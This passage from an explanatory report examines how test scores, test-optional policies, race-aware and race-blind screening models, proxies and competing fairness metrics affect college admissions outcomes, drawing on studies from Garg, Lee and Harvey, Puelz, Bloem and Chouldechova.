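Opponents of testing point to gaps between groups. *Test-optional admission during the pandemic and implications for college selectivity and enrollment* (2024), from the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), traces the test-optional movement to inequities in who takes the tests, who prepares for them and who scores well. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites research in which 78% of high-income students but only 8% of lower-income students used a test preparation service. It also cites a finding that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither test.

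Supporters of testing reply that the gaps existed before the test and that scores add information about a student that the rest of the application lacks. A University of California task force concluded in 2020 that scores predicted success better for underrepresented groups than for others, but the university dropped them anyway. The debate there has since reopened. *Who wins when colleges drop SAT requirements?* (Barnum, 2026) describes a claim that many supporters now make, that scores help disadvantaged students. MIT gave a similar reason for requiring tests again in 2022, saying that scores identify capable applicants "who lack access to advanced coursework".

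Studies appear to conflict on whether high school grades or test scores better predict how students do in college. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine, 2024) found that students with a 1600 on the SAT earned first-year GPAs 0.43 points higher than students with a 1200, while students with a 4.0 in high school earned GPAs less than 0.1 points higher than students with a 3.2. *High School GPAs and ACT Scores as Predictors of College Completion* (Allensworth and Clark, 2020) found that, among graduates of Chicago's public schools, grades predicted college completion about five times as strongly as ACT scores did.

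Both results can be right. Chicago's graduates went to many kinds of college with a wide range of grades, while nearly everyone at an Ivy-Plus college had close to straight As, the same range restriction that affected the British medical school results. The studies also measured different outcomes, and finishing a degree takes persistence, which four years of grades measure much better than a three-hour test does. At very selective colleges, which have the most use for a filter, the evidence favors test scores over high school grades as a predictor of college grades.

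An SAT score of 1350 is more impressive from a school where the average is 900 than from one where it is 1300, and an admissions officer who knows the averages can see that. Dartmouth's faculty study argued for reading scores this way. A model can do the same only if its features include the school's average or the difference between the applicant's score and that average. A filter that sorts by raw score misses the poor applicants whom supporters of testing want to find.

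The College Board made a more sweeping version of the argument in its announcement for the class of 2026, saying that more than 82% of Black and Latino students had SAT scores that affirmed or exceeded their high-school grades. The share among all test takers works out to about two-thirds. The College Board, which sells the test, did not explain how it matched scores with grades, and a score that only "affirms" a modest grade is unlikely to get a student into a selective college.

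### Over-prediction

When a single formula predicts first-year grades for all of a college's students from their high-school grades and test scores, Black and Hispanic students usually earn lower grades than predicted. A 2001 review by the psychometrician John Young put the average difference at about a tenth of a grade point for Black students and slightly less for Hispanic students. The difference is larger when the formula uses high-school grades alone.

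Defenders of the tests read this as evidence that scores are not biased against these groups. If a 1250 understated a Black applicant's ability, she would tend to do better than predicted. The finding is a strong answer to that particular charge.

The cause of these errors is much less clear. Students who work long hours, worry about money or feel out of place may earn lower grades than their preparation would allow, in which case the errors reflect something about the college. Earlier schooling probably accounts for some of the errors, since Zwick and Himelfarb (2011) found that they shrank when the formula included the socioeconomic level of a student's high school.

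Chance plays a smaller part. Any test score contains some luck, so if a student scores well above her group's average, the best estimate of her true score is a little closer to that average than the score she got. If a white student and a Black student both score 1300, and a tenth of each score's distance from the group average is luck, the best estimates are 1278 and 1260. At the rate Friedman and colleagues found, that 18-point gap corresponds to about 0.02 of a grade point, roughly a fifth of the usual difference.

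The selective labels problem may also have contributed to the over-prediction of Black students' grades. Before 2023, when many selective colleges gave weight to race, a white applicant with a middling score probably needed stronger recommendation letters to get in than a Black applicant with the same score. White students admitted with such scores would then tend to earn better grades than the formula predicted. If so, the over-prediction should shrink in classes admitted since the Supreme Court's ruling that year.

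A race-blind first-pass filter trained to predict college grades is unlikely to underrate Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on test scores. It would probably rate them slightly too high relative to the grades they later earn, but it could still leave most of them out of the top pool, because the gap in scores is much larger than this error. The over-prediction does not show whether first-year grades are the right basis for selection.

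### What a college loses and gains by dropping the test

Garg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the dispute. They assume two groups with the same distribution of ability and a college that estimates each applicant's ability from imperfect signals such as grades, letters and a test score. The college knows how reliable each signal is for each group. It can correct for a signal that is too low on average for one group, but not for one that is noisier.

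Two applicants whose files look equally strong can get different decisions if one file is a noisier measure of ability. In a hypothetical example, ability has a standard deviation of 1. Group A's grades and letters come from schools the college knows well and have a typical error of 0.7. Group B's come from unfamiliar schools and have a typical error of 1.4. A sensible college would allow for this error by counting only about two-thirds of the distance between an A applicant's file and the average, and one-third for a B applicant. If both applicants' files look 1.8 above average, the college estimates their ability at 1.2 for the one from A and 0.6 for the one from B. If it admits applicants with estimates above 1.0, only the one from A gets in.

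Now add a test with an error of 0.7 for everyone, and keep the bar where it is.

| | Group A admitted | Group B admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 11% | 4% |
| Test, and everybody takes it | 13% | 12% |
| Test, and only half of group B takes it | 13% | 6% |

The test nearly closes the gap because it adds the most information about the people the college knew least about. But a college that requires a score gets no applications from people without one. In this example, the requirement helps group B if more than about 35% of its members take the test, and hurts it if fewer do. Garg and colleagues call these two effects information and access. In simulations using application and transcript data from the University of Texas at Austin, they found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved both the academic strength and the diversity of the admitted class, and others in which it worsened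 both.

They also let applicants decide whether a test is worth its cost. A college's best policy then depends on what its rivals require, even when every applicant prefers that college. Most Ivy-Plus universities now require scores and most other selective colleges do not, so the effect of a testing policy at one college may not carry over to another.

The model assumes equal ability for simplicity. Critics on either side could object to this, since unequal schooling presumably leaves real differences in preparation by age 17. The point about noise holds without the assumption. It applies particularly well to learned filters, because a filter trained on few applicants from a certain kind of school has little basis for estimating what a grade from there is worth.

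Klasik's point that early adopters of test-optional policies saw little change in who enrolled fits a study of 99 colleges that adopted them between 2005–06 and 2015–16. The Hechinger Report's *Test-optional policies didn’t do much to diversify college student populations* reports that these colleges became about one percentage point more diverse. Others cite the same study as finding a 10–12% rise in the enrollment of underrepresented minorities. The two descriptions are consistent because the colleges enrolled few such students to begin with, so a 10–12% rise changed their overall makeup only slightly. Earlier research mostly found no effect on diversity, although Education Next's *Test Optional Offers Benefits but It’s Not Enough* cautions that much of it concerned private liberal arts colleges.

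Dropping a test can also change who applies. Garg and colleagues cite figures from Berkeley, where doctoral applications from underrepresented minorities rose 42% after the university stopped requiring the GRE, compared with 19% for graduate applications overall. The pandemic had begun by then, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

### One school of science before and after

*Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions* (Van Busum and Fang, 2024) examines this change at a single institution. It uses about 19,500 applications to the School of Science at Indiana University–Purdue University Indianapolis, a large urban university that made test scores optional from spring 2021. Before then, applicants generally needed an SAT score of at least 1080 and a grade average of at least 3.0 to enter the school directly. Afterward, applicants who withheld their scores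 needed a 3.3 average and adequate results in high-school mathematics.

Van Busum and Fang applied both the old and new thresholds to applicants from the test-required years. Non-white applicants made up 33% of those who met the old threshold and 39% of those who met the new one. First-generation college students made up 18% and 24%. These changes are larger than those found in the national studies, probably because the school used fixed thresholds, so changing the rule changed the outcome directly. At colleges with holistic review, by contrast, readers were already making allowances.

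They also trained models to predict the school's decisions and measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among applicants and seeing how much accuracy fell. In the test-required years, shuffling test scores lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, while shuffling grades lowered it by only 5 or 6. Once scores were gone, shuffling grades lowered accuracy by 28 points.

The models wrongly rejected non-white applicants more often than white ones. Among applicants the school had admitted, the model for the test-required years rejected 13.5% of non-white applicants and 7.9% of white ones. For the test-optional years, the rates were 6.5% and 3.6%. When the researchers removed test scores from all six years of data but kept the original decisions as the target, the rates rose to 16.5% and 8.5%. The model for the test-required years also wrongly accepted 19.7% of the white applicants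 the school had rejected, compared with 11.3% of the non-white ones. All of these models included the applicant's race as a feature.

Van Busum and Fang treat the errors as a warning about using AI in admissions. The warning is fair, but part of the problem is specific to their method. The school required both a high enough test score and a high enough grade average, and their model's single straight boundary between admitted and rejected applicants can't reproduce that rule exactly. Applying the written rule directly would have produced fewer errors than the model's 12%. The last experiment is the most relevant to other colleges. If a college removes test scores from its data but keeps training on decisions that depended on them, the model has to estimate the scores from the remaining data, and in this experiment the estimates were worse for non-white applicants.

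### Activities, legacy status and where an applicant lives

Comparisons between white and underrepresented applicants leave out Asian American applicants, who have the highest scores of any group. *The disparate impacts of college admissions policies on Asian American applicants* (Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues, 2024) covers 685,709 applications that 292,795 Asian American and white students sent to 11 very selective colleges between 2015–16 and 2019–20. The data include who attended these colleges but not who was admitted. This somewhat weakens the study's evidence about admissions, though most admitted students enroll and the colleges meet their full financial need.

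At the same test score, Asian American applicants were mostly less likely than white applicants to attend one of the colleges. Among applicants with an ACT score of 34 or an equivalent SAT score, 16% of white and 9% of South Asian applicants did. The researchers then compared applicants who were alike in more and more respects. The table gives the odds of attending relative to similar white applicants, where 1 means no difference.

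| Applicants alike in | South Asian | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year and colleges applied to | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Also test scores | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Also grades, advanced exams and activities | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Also sex, family background and legacy status | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Everything recorded, including location and school | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

An odds ratio of 0.51 means that if 12 in 100 white applicants attend, six or seven in 100 comparable South Asian applicants do. The odds ratio for all Asian American applicants was 0.72.

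Legacy status accounts for a good part of the difference. Among high scorers, white applicants were about three times as likely as East or Southeast Asian applicants to have a parent who had attended the college, and almost six times as likely as South Asian applicants. Legacy applicants were more than twice as likely to attend as others with the same score, regardless of ethnicity. Legacy status therefore favors white applicants as a group over Asian applicants, even if it has the same effect for everyone who has it.

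Location has a similar effect. Even white applicants without a family tie attended less often when they came from states where many of the high scorers were Asian American, which suggests that these colleges spread their places across the country in a way that disadvantages applicants from a few crowded states. A model trained on such a college's decisions would learn to give lower scores to applicants from those states, and possibly from particular high schools, even without any information about race.

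Some of the gap remains for South and East Asian applicants after these adjustments. Grossman and colleagues had no essays, letters or interview ratings, so the remaining gap could exist because white applicants were stronger in those areas. They doubt that this fully explains it, because earlier work found that teachers write similar letters for comparable Asian American and white students, and because the gap at Harvard persisted when researchers accounted for the admissions staff's own academic ratings. Prejudice may account for part of the remaining gap, but these data cannot establish that. The gap disappears entirely for Southeast Asian applicants, which a single "Asian" category would hide.

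Activities are the hardest feature to interpret, because a model has only the applicants' own descriptions of them. In Grossman and colleagues' data, Asian American applicants reported fewer hours of activities than white applicants, and selecting high scorers who also reported many hours produced a smaller Asian American share than selecting on scores alone. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Beyond Standardized Tests*, used several million Common App applications and found that white, Asian American and wealthier students listed more activities and more leadership positions than Black, Latino, Native American and poorer students. Joan's fifteen hours a week in a pharmacy fill one line on the form, while a classmate's three clubs and two presidencies fill several. A model that counts entries or rewards words like "president" will score the classmate higher unless it has learned that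 paid work matters to the committee.

### The filter before the application

Colleges filter some students before they apply anywhere. The College Board, ACT and other companies sell the names and addresses of high-school students. Colleges choose which names to buy by setting filters such as a score range, a grade average or a list of postcodes, then send those students letters and emails. Ozan Jaquette of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Karina Salazar of the University of Arizona obtained public universities' orders through public-records requests. They found that universities often combined minimum scores with filters for particular places, and that these choices lowered the share of Black and Hispanic students among the names they bought, especially when a university was looking for out-of-state students, who pay more.

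In the class of 2025, Black students were 13% of SAT takers but only about 4% of those who scored 1200 or more. Hispanic students were 27% of takers and about 12% of that higher-scoring group. If a college buys only the names of students who scored 1200 or more, Black and Hispanic students therefore make up a much smaller share of its prospects than of all test takers, even before it filters by postcode.

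Many students who never hear from a college apply anyway. Those who don't apply are missing from the college's application records, so a screening model trained on those records learns nothing about them, and a comparison of selection rates among applicants leaves them out.

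## What happens when race is taken out of the model

Before the 2023 ruling, a college could include an applicant's race in its screening model, which would be hard to defend now. The effect of removing race depends on what the model is trained to predict. If it was trained on past admissions decisions, race mostly reflects whatever preference the committee had. If it was trained to predict college grades, race helps in interpreting the rest of the file, because the same letter or grade may mean different things for different groups.

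### Sorting one college's applicants with and without race

*Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), by Jinsook Lee, Harvey and colleagues, reports the main experiment on models of past decisions. Jinsook Lee is not the Hansol Lee of the 2023 study, though Kizilcec and Joachims worked on both papers. The experiment used 59,833 regular-round applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university over four seasons, from 2019–20 to 2022–23. The researchers trained boosted decision trees on the first three seasons to predict admission, then ranked the 15,540 applicants of the fourth. Their top pool was the highest-scored 20%, about 3,100 people competing for fewer than 800 offers.

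The university went test-optional in 2020–21, and about a third of its applicants since then have sent no SAT or ACT score. According to the published paper, the admissions office then began sorting applications by machine-generated scores instead of test scores. The preprint, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), said only that the office had explored the idea. If the published wording is right, this is a rare documented case of a college sorting first-year undergraduate applications by a machine-learned score.

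The researchers then retrained the model several times, each time without certain features. One version left out the 12 features on race and ethnicity. Another left out only the applicant's intended major, which matters at a college with limited room in popular subjects such as computer science. A third left out 29 features that applicants cannot control: the same 12 plus those on sex, family income, citizenship, parents' education and type of school. The table shows the make-up of each version's top pool. Low-income applicants are those who received a fee waiver, and first-generation applicants are the first in their family to attend college.

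| | URM | Low-income | First-generation | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| Model with every feature | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Model without intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Model without race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Model without any uncontrollable feature | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Deleting the major barely changed the pool, while deleting race cut the URM share by 62%. The pattern held when the researchers moved the cutoff up or down, although the differences shrank as the pool grew.

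They also built a stand-in for the sorting that colleges did before machine learning. It ranks applicants by the highest mathematics course they have taken and then by test score, placing those who sent no score at the bottom of each course level. The university had admitted or waitlisted only 37% of the rule's top pool, so the learned models were considerably better at finding the applicants its staff favored. The paper shows the URM share of this pool only in a chart, without giving a number. The nearest comparison is the SAT sort in the 2023 study, where URM applicants' share of the Top pool was well below their share of all applicants. Lee, Harvey and colleagues expect their rule to penalize URM applicants too, because many of the high schools these applicants attend offer no calculus. Switching from such a rule to a race-blind model may therefore improve URM applicants' chances of an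 early reading, though the same model with race would improve them far more.

### What the fall from 53% to 20% measures

The published shares imply that, with race in the data, the model selected about 65% of URM applicants and 11% of other applicants for the top pool. Without race, it selected about 25% and 19%, respectively. URM applicants were still selected at a higher rate, so they made up 20% of the pool compared with 16% of all applicants.

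The 53% came from the university's decisions. In the 2022–23 regular round, URM applicants were 51% of those admitted, which means the university admitted about 16% of its URM applicants and 3% of the others. A model trained to predict the admissions committee's choices learned to rank URM applicants high, and it could no longer do so without the race columns. Most of the fall therefore reflects the committee's preference, which the model had copied.

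The 51% covers only the regular round, because the data leave out early applicants. In the 2023 study, which counted both rounds at a similar university, URM applicants were 27% of those admitted. A college that fills many places early from a less diverse group may favor URM applicants more strongly in the regular round. If it does, an experiment on that round alone will show a larger fall than one on the whole class.

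The URM category also hides differences between the groups in it. When the researchers retrained both models on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, most groups' places in the pool became less predictable without race. Black applicants' places became slightly more predictable, because more of them now landed outside the top pool nearly every time. This suggests removing race hurt Black applicants more than Hispanic applicants, but the paper does not report separate shares for the two groups.

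### Whether academic merit changed

Lee, Harvey and colleagues conclude that removing race from the model makes the pool less diverse without making it meaningfully stronger. Among applicants who sent scores, the average test percentile rose from 97.0 to 97.8, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The share of the pool that the university had admitted or waitlisted rose from 47% to 49%.

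The ten-point rise is an average over the whole pool, most of which may not have changed. About 1,000 URM applicants, a third of the pool, lost their places to other applicants. If that swap accounts for the entire rise, their replacements scored about 30 points higher on average. That is still a small difference, about an eighth of the SAT's standard deviation.

The true difference could be larger for two reasons. Nationally, URM applicants are less likely to report a score, and applicants tend to withhold low ones, so the average may leave out more low scores from the group that lost places. Percentiles also flatten differences at the top of the scale, where moving from the 98th to the 100th takes at least 50 SAT points, compared with about 30 from the 92nd to the 94th. Even so, the race-aware pool's average score was near 1480, which few test takers from any ethnic group reach, so the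 evidence does not suggest that the pool was full of weak applicants.

The other measure depends on the judgment of a committee that considered race. Partly for this reason, the researchers included waitlisted applicants, whom the university had judged good enough to admit if it had room. The published shares imply that about 12% of waitlisted applicants were URM, compared with 51% of those admitted, so race seems to have counted most in the final choice among qualified applicants. When the researchers trained the models to predict either admission or waitlisting, the race-aware model's pool had a lower URM share than before, and removing race lowered it further. They suggest this target as a reasonable option for colleges worried about carrying past racial preferences forward, but they do not test whether waitlisted students would have earned good grades.

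### The objection that the preference was unfair

Critics of affirmative action see the same fall as the end of an injustice. In *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*, Puelz (2026) makes their case with 11,242 applications to Texas Tech University's medical school in 2021 and 2022, before the ruling. The school accepted 6.5% of white, 5.2% of Asian, 4.4% of Hispanic and 3.0% of Black applicants. Puelz sorted applicants into ten equal bands by their college grades and their scores on the MCAT, the standard medical school entrance test. In the fourth band from the top, the school accepted 14.9% of Black applicants, 7.5% of white ones and 3.3% of Asian ones. The numbers are small, though, as the 14.9% represents seven of 47 applicants.

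Puelz also fitted a logistic regression to the decisions, then set the weights on race to zero while keeping the number of places the same. Lee, Harvey and colleagues used a similar method, but Puelz did not retrain the model, so the weights on other features could not change to make up for part of race's effect. The table covers the 518 accepted applicants with complete records.

| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black | Other |
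|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 233 | 134 | 82 | 29 | 40 |
| Predicted with no weight on race | 211 | 189 | 62 | 20 | 36 |

Asian applicants would have gained 55 places, by far the largest change, and white applicants would have lost 22. In the full regression, Asian applicants had about 40% lower odds of acceptance than white applicants with the same record, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The advantages of Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones were small enough that chance could explain them. Puelz concludes that the school preferred Black and Hispanic applicants to both white and Asian ones, but his figures support this much better for the comparison with Asian applicants than with white ones.

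A model can learn a penalty against Asian applicants separately from a preference for underrepresented minority (URM) applicants. Grossman and colleagues stress that a college could keep its URM share constant and still admit Asian American students at the same rate as white students with similar credentials. In Puelz's simulation, removing only the Asian penalty gave Asian applicants 49 more places, 30 of them from white applicants, 10 from Hispanic applicants and four from Black applicants. A race-blind model would give Asian applicants at such a school more places, mainly taken from white applicants, unless it reproduced the penalty through other features.

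Puelz's data did not include letters, essays, interview ratings or home states, all of which a medical school might reasonably consider. He acknowledges that differences within a band come either from race or from something the data do not record. His results are therefore good evidence that applicants with equal scores did not have equal chances of admission, but weaker evidence of the reason.

The finding that merit barely changed weakens the complaint that affirmative action fills colleges with unprepared students. Defenders can add that a college with a surplus of strong applicants can choose a diverse class with little academic loss. A critic can accept all of that and still object that race should not decide between two applicants who are about equally strong. On that view, the smaller the academic difference, the more clearly race decided the outcome. No measurement of the top pool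 can resolve this disagreement, because it is about what a college may take into account.

### The same record can mean different things

Deleting race from a model that predicts college grades has a different effect than deleting it from one that copies a committee's preferences. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that a race-blind model can serve Black applicants worse than one that uses their race. They compared the students that different models would admit, holding the share of weak students at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by the race-blind model, 11% when the researchers adjusted its inputs for race, and 19% with the race-aware model.

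They illustrate the argument with recommendation letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher's letter is scored out of ten and that each additional point corresponds to a college GPA 0.3 higher. White students with a 7 average 3.1, and those with an 8 average 3.4. Suppose also that teachers underrate Black students by one point. Black students with a 7 should have had an 8, so they average 3.4.

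A race-blind model has to make the same prediction for everyone with a letter rating of 7. If nine in ten of those applicants are white, it predicts 0.9 × 3.1 + 0.1 × 3.4, or 3.13. It predicts 3.28 for a white applicant with a 7.5, who will probably earn 3.25, and so ranks him above a Black applicant with a 7, who would probably earn 3.4. A race-aware model ranks her first because Black students with a 7 earn the same grades as white students with an 8. This correction doesn't require knowing why the letters are low, but it does require comparing letters with later grades separately for each group, which can't be done without data on race.

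This kind of correction can also lower a group's predictions. Formulas based on grades and test scores usually over-predict Black students' college grades, so a race-aware model would often reduce those predictions. A college that admitted strictly by predicted grades would then take fewer Black applicants.

The gain that Kleinberg and colleagues report therefore probably comes mainly from ranking applicants better within each group. Suppose that high school grades are the best guide to success for group A, but that group B's schools grade inconsistently, so advanced mathematics courses are a better guide for its applicants. A race-blind model trained mostly on group A will rank group B by grades. Its first 50 choices from group B might include seven who later struggle, or 14%, and its next 50 might include 13. A college that wants no more than 14% to struggle has to stop at 50. If a model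 ranked group B by advanced mathematics courses instead, its first 100 choices might include only 14 who struggle, and the college could admit twice as many applicants from group B without lowering its standard.

Garg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. With no legal limits, a college that wanted both strong students and a diverse class would estimate ability separately within each group, rank each group by those estimates and take the top of each list. The last step uses a different cutoff for each group, which the 2023 ruling most plainly rules out. American colleges therefore cannot simply adopt the race-aware model that produced the 19%.

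Kleinberg and colleagues argue that dropping biased inputs such as letters would, in many settings, leave little useful data. They also argue that an algorithm can detect much better than a person which inputs mean something different for one group. That advantage depends on having college grades from enough students in each group, so at most colleges a separate estimate for Native American applicants could easily be worse than the shared one.

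### Why deleting the column does not delete race

Other features often reveal part of what the race column recorded. Suppose that a past committee gave every applicant from group B ten extra points and ignored where applicants lived. Applicants come from two neighborhoods: Eastside, where 80% belong to group B, and Westside, where 10% do. A model trained with race gives ten points for group B and none for neighborhood. In the committee's scores, Eastside applicants did better than their records explain by eight points on average, and Westside applicants by one. A model trained without race therefore gives eight points to everyone from Eastside and one to everyone from Westside.

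| | Points with race in the model | Points without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, Eastside | 10 | 8 |
| Group A, Eastside | 0 | 8 |
| Group B, Westside | 10 | 1 |
| Group A, Westside | 0 | 1 |

The model now uses neighborhood as a proxy for group. If Joan belongs to group A and lives in Eastside, she gains eight points that the committee would not have given her, while a group B applicant from Westside loses nine. The model still treats the groups differently on average, but it now makes errors about individuals, and the largest errors affect people who live where their group is rare. With more features, such as school, family education and activities, a model can predict race more accurately and reproduce more of the old preference. The same process can preserve a penalty. This would have happened at St George's if the programmer had deleted the penalty for foreign names and retrained the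 program on the panel's past decisions.

At the engineering college, deleting the race columns cut the URM share of the pool from 53% to 20%. If the remaining features had revealed race perfectly, the share would have stayed at 53%, so the proxies recovered only a small part of the preference. The researchers had already removed names and contact details, which would have been among the strongest clues to race. The share fell further, to 15%, when they also removed income, parents' education, citizenship, sex and type of school. This could mean that these features were acting as proxies for race, or equally that the committee valued poor and first-generation applicants for their own sake. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, a problem that also matters to courts.

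Removing race did not make the model worse at finding applicants whom the university had admitted or waitlisted. This result is only limited reassurance, because waitlisted applicants outnumbered admitted ones by about three to one, and race seems to have mattered much less to who was waitlisted. In a model that predicts college grades, the harm from removing race appears in whichever group's records are interpreted wrongly, and the gap between 7% and 19% in Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison is one estimate of that harm.

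People can also use proxies on purpose. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, considers a college that may not use race but still wants a minimum share of URM students. His theory predicts that the college will favor applicants within every group who resemble URM applicants. At the University of California, Los Angeles, which was under a state ban, protests over low Black enrollment led to a redesigned admissions process in 2006, and decisions shifted as he predicted. In the example above, the university would deliberately add points for Eastside. Group B would gain on average, but the same points would go to Eastside applicants in both groups, and group B applicants from Westside would get none.

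### The classes that entered after the ruling

The clearest national evidence on what happened next comes from *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from their survey of admissions offices. They linked the records of 12.6 million students who took a College Board exam to the colleges where they enrolled, then compared the class that entered in fall 2024, the first admitted under the ruling, with earlier classes.

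They estimate that the URM share of entering students fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, or about 18%, at colleges that admit fewer than a quarter of applicants, and by about one point at selective public colleges. To separate the ruling's effect from other changes that year, they compared colleges that had just lost the right to consider race with public colleges in nine states that had already banned it. The botched launch of the federal financial aid form that winter could also have kept some students away. But that should mainly have hurt poorer students, and the share of students from lower-income neighborhoods at highly selective colleges rose slightly.

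The change was largest for high scorers. Among URM students who scored 1500 on the SAT and went to college, the share entering one of the 12 Ivy Plus colleges fell from 25.6% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2024. Their chance of entering a selective public university rose by 4.4 percentage points. Other students' chances hardly changed at any score, partly because the places that URM students lost were divided among a much larger group. URM students' destinations became more like those of other students with the same scores, as one would expect if colleges had stopped giving URM applicants a preference.

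The national fall of 18% is in the same direction as the result of the experiment at the engineering college, but it is much smaller than the 62% fall in that college's top pool. A top pool is an intermediate list, and readers can still admit people from below it or reject people in it. The experiment also covered only the regular round at one college, where URM applicants' share of admissions was unusually high. And it changed only the model, while real colleges could adapt by giving more weight to low income, and applicants by writing about how race had affected their lives. Deleting race from the model reduced low-income applicants' share of the simulated pool from 31% to 26%, while the national share of entrants from lower-income neighborhoods rose by about one point at highly selective colleges. The two studies define low income differently, but the contrast suggests that colleges did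 more than remove race from consideration.

Some commentators think the forecasts were too gloomy. The Federalist's *Basing College Admissions on Merit Instead of Skin Is Good for Everyone* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, cites a report by James Murphy for the nonprofit Class Action, which looked at 2024 freshmen at more than 3,000 colleges rather than a few famous ones. Such a broad count is bound to show smaller changes, since most of those colleges admit most applicants and had no racial preference to give up. The report is also consistent with Bloem and colleagues' finding that URM students shifted to less selective colleges. The share of URM college-goers who entered public colleges that admit more than 60% of applicants rose from 63.7% to 65.9%. The national total can stay almost the same when URM enrollment falls at the most selective colleges and rises elsewhere, but a first-pass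 filter matters most at the colleges where enrollment fell.

Bloem and colleagues' data end with the class of fall 2024, so they show the initial decline but not whether it continued in the classes of 2025 and 2026. Changes in how applicants answer the question on race make later comparisons harder. Prakash (2025), in *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*, studied applications to a graduate computer science program at a large research university, which may not be typical. After the ruling, 66% more applicants declined to state their race, while applications from underrepresented groups fell. If 100 of a college's 1,000 entrants are Black and 20 of them stop answering the question, the published share drops from 10% to 8% with no change in who enrolled. Bloem and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they took students' race from College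 Board records, which use the same categories every year. Colleges that compare their own classes using only application forms do not avoid it.

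## When prediction errors fall unevenly on groups

When a model predicts how students will do at college, its mistakes can differ between ethnic groups even if race is not one of its inputs. A *false negative* is a prediction of failure for a student who would succeed, and a *false positive* is a prediction of success for a student who would fail. A model can be equally accurate for two groups while making mostly false negatives for one and mostly false positives for the other.

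When a first-pass filter produces a false negative, staff read an able applicant's file later, or never if the college drops low-scored files. A false positive helps the applicant at first, because staff read the file early. But the top pool has a fixed size, so each false positive takes a place that an abler applicant could have had. An applicant admitted this way may also leave with debt and no degree.

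The effects of prediction errors reverse when a college uses predictions to decide whom to tutor or advise. A student wrongly predicted to fail gets help she doesn't need, and one wrongly predicted to succeed gets none. Much of the research on unequal errors concerns models built to direct this kind of help.

### Ways to compare two groups

Suppose a college has 1,600 applicants, 800 from group A and 800 from group B, and uses a model to predict which of them would succeed there.

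| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | would succeed ÷ all applicants | 480/800 = 60% | 320/800 = 40% |
| Selection rate | predicted to succeed ÷ all applicants | 450/800 = 56% | 300/800 = 38% |
| False negative rate | would succeed but predicted to fail ÷ would succeed | 120/480 = 25% | 80/320 = 25% |
| False positive rate | would fail but predicted to succeed ÷ would fail | 90/320 = 28% | 60/480 = 12.5% |
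| Positive predictive value | predicted to succeed and would ÷ predicted to succeed | 360/450 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |

Every row after the first corresponds to a definition of fairness. Researchers call equal selection rates *statistical parity*. Equal false negative rates, or *equal opportunity*, give able applicants the same chance regardless of group. If false positive rates are also equal, the model satisfies *equalized odds*. Equal positive predictive values, or *predictive parity*, mean a prediction of success is equally reliable for both groups.

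*Calibration* applies this last idea to the whole range of scores. If a model gives 100 applicants from each group a 70% chance of success, about 70 from each group should succeed. Staff who act on scores have good reason to want this. If a 70% score meant 80% for one group and 60% for another, they would be right to read the same score differently depending on the applicant's race. An able applicant whom the filter passed over has more reason to care about the false negative rate.

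### Why the measures conflict

The model in the table treats the groups equally by two measures and unequally by the other two. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable when success rates differ and predictions are imperfect. The proof is a formula that links the measures within a single group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

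Here p is the group's success rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The formula comes from counting. Of the 480 people in group A who would succeed, the model identifies 75%, or 360. If 80% of its predictions of success are right, there is one wrong prediction for every four right ones, or 90 in total. Those 90 are among the 320 people who would fail, so the false positive rate is 28%. In group B the same steps give 60 wrong predictions among the 480 who would fail, so the rate is 12.5%. *Equal opportunity* and predictive parity can therefore hold together, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also notes, but only if the false positive rates differ.

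Suppose the college requires equal false positive rates and somehow removes 50 of group A's 90 false positives without losing anyone who would succeed. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 12.5% and a false negative rate of 25%. But 90% of the people selected from group A (360 of 400) would succeed, compared with 80% in group B. A prediction of success is now more reliable for group A than for group B, so an application reader who knew this would have a reason to prefer group A's members.

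Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who would succeed have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would fail. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups succeed at the same rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its success rate, p. If people who would succeed average a score of x and people who would fail average y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, and so y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too, unless x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. With success rates of 60% and 40% and an x of 0.70 in both groups, people who would fail average 0.45 in the first group and 0.20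 in the second.

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organization, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates.

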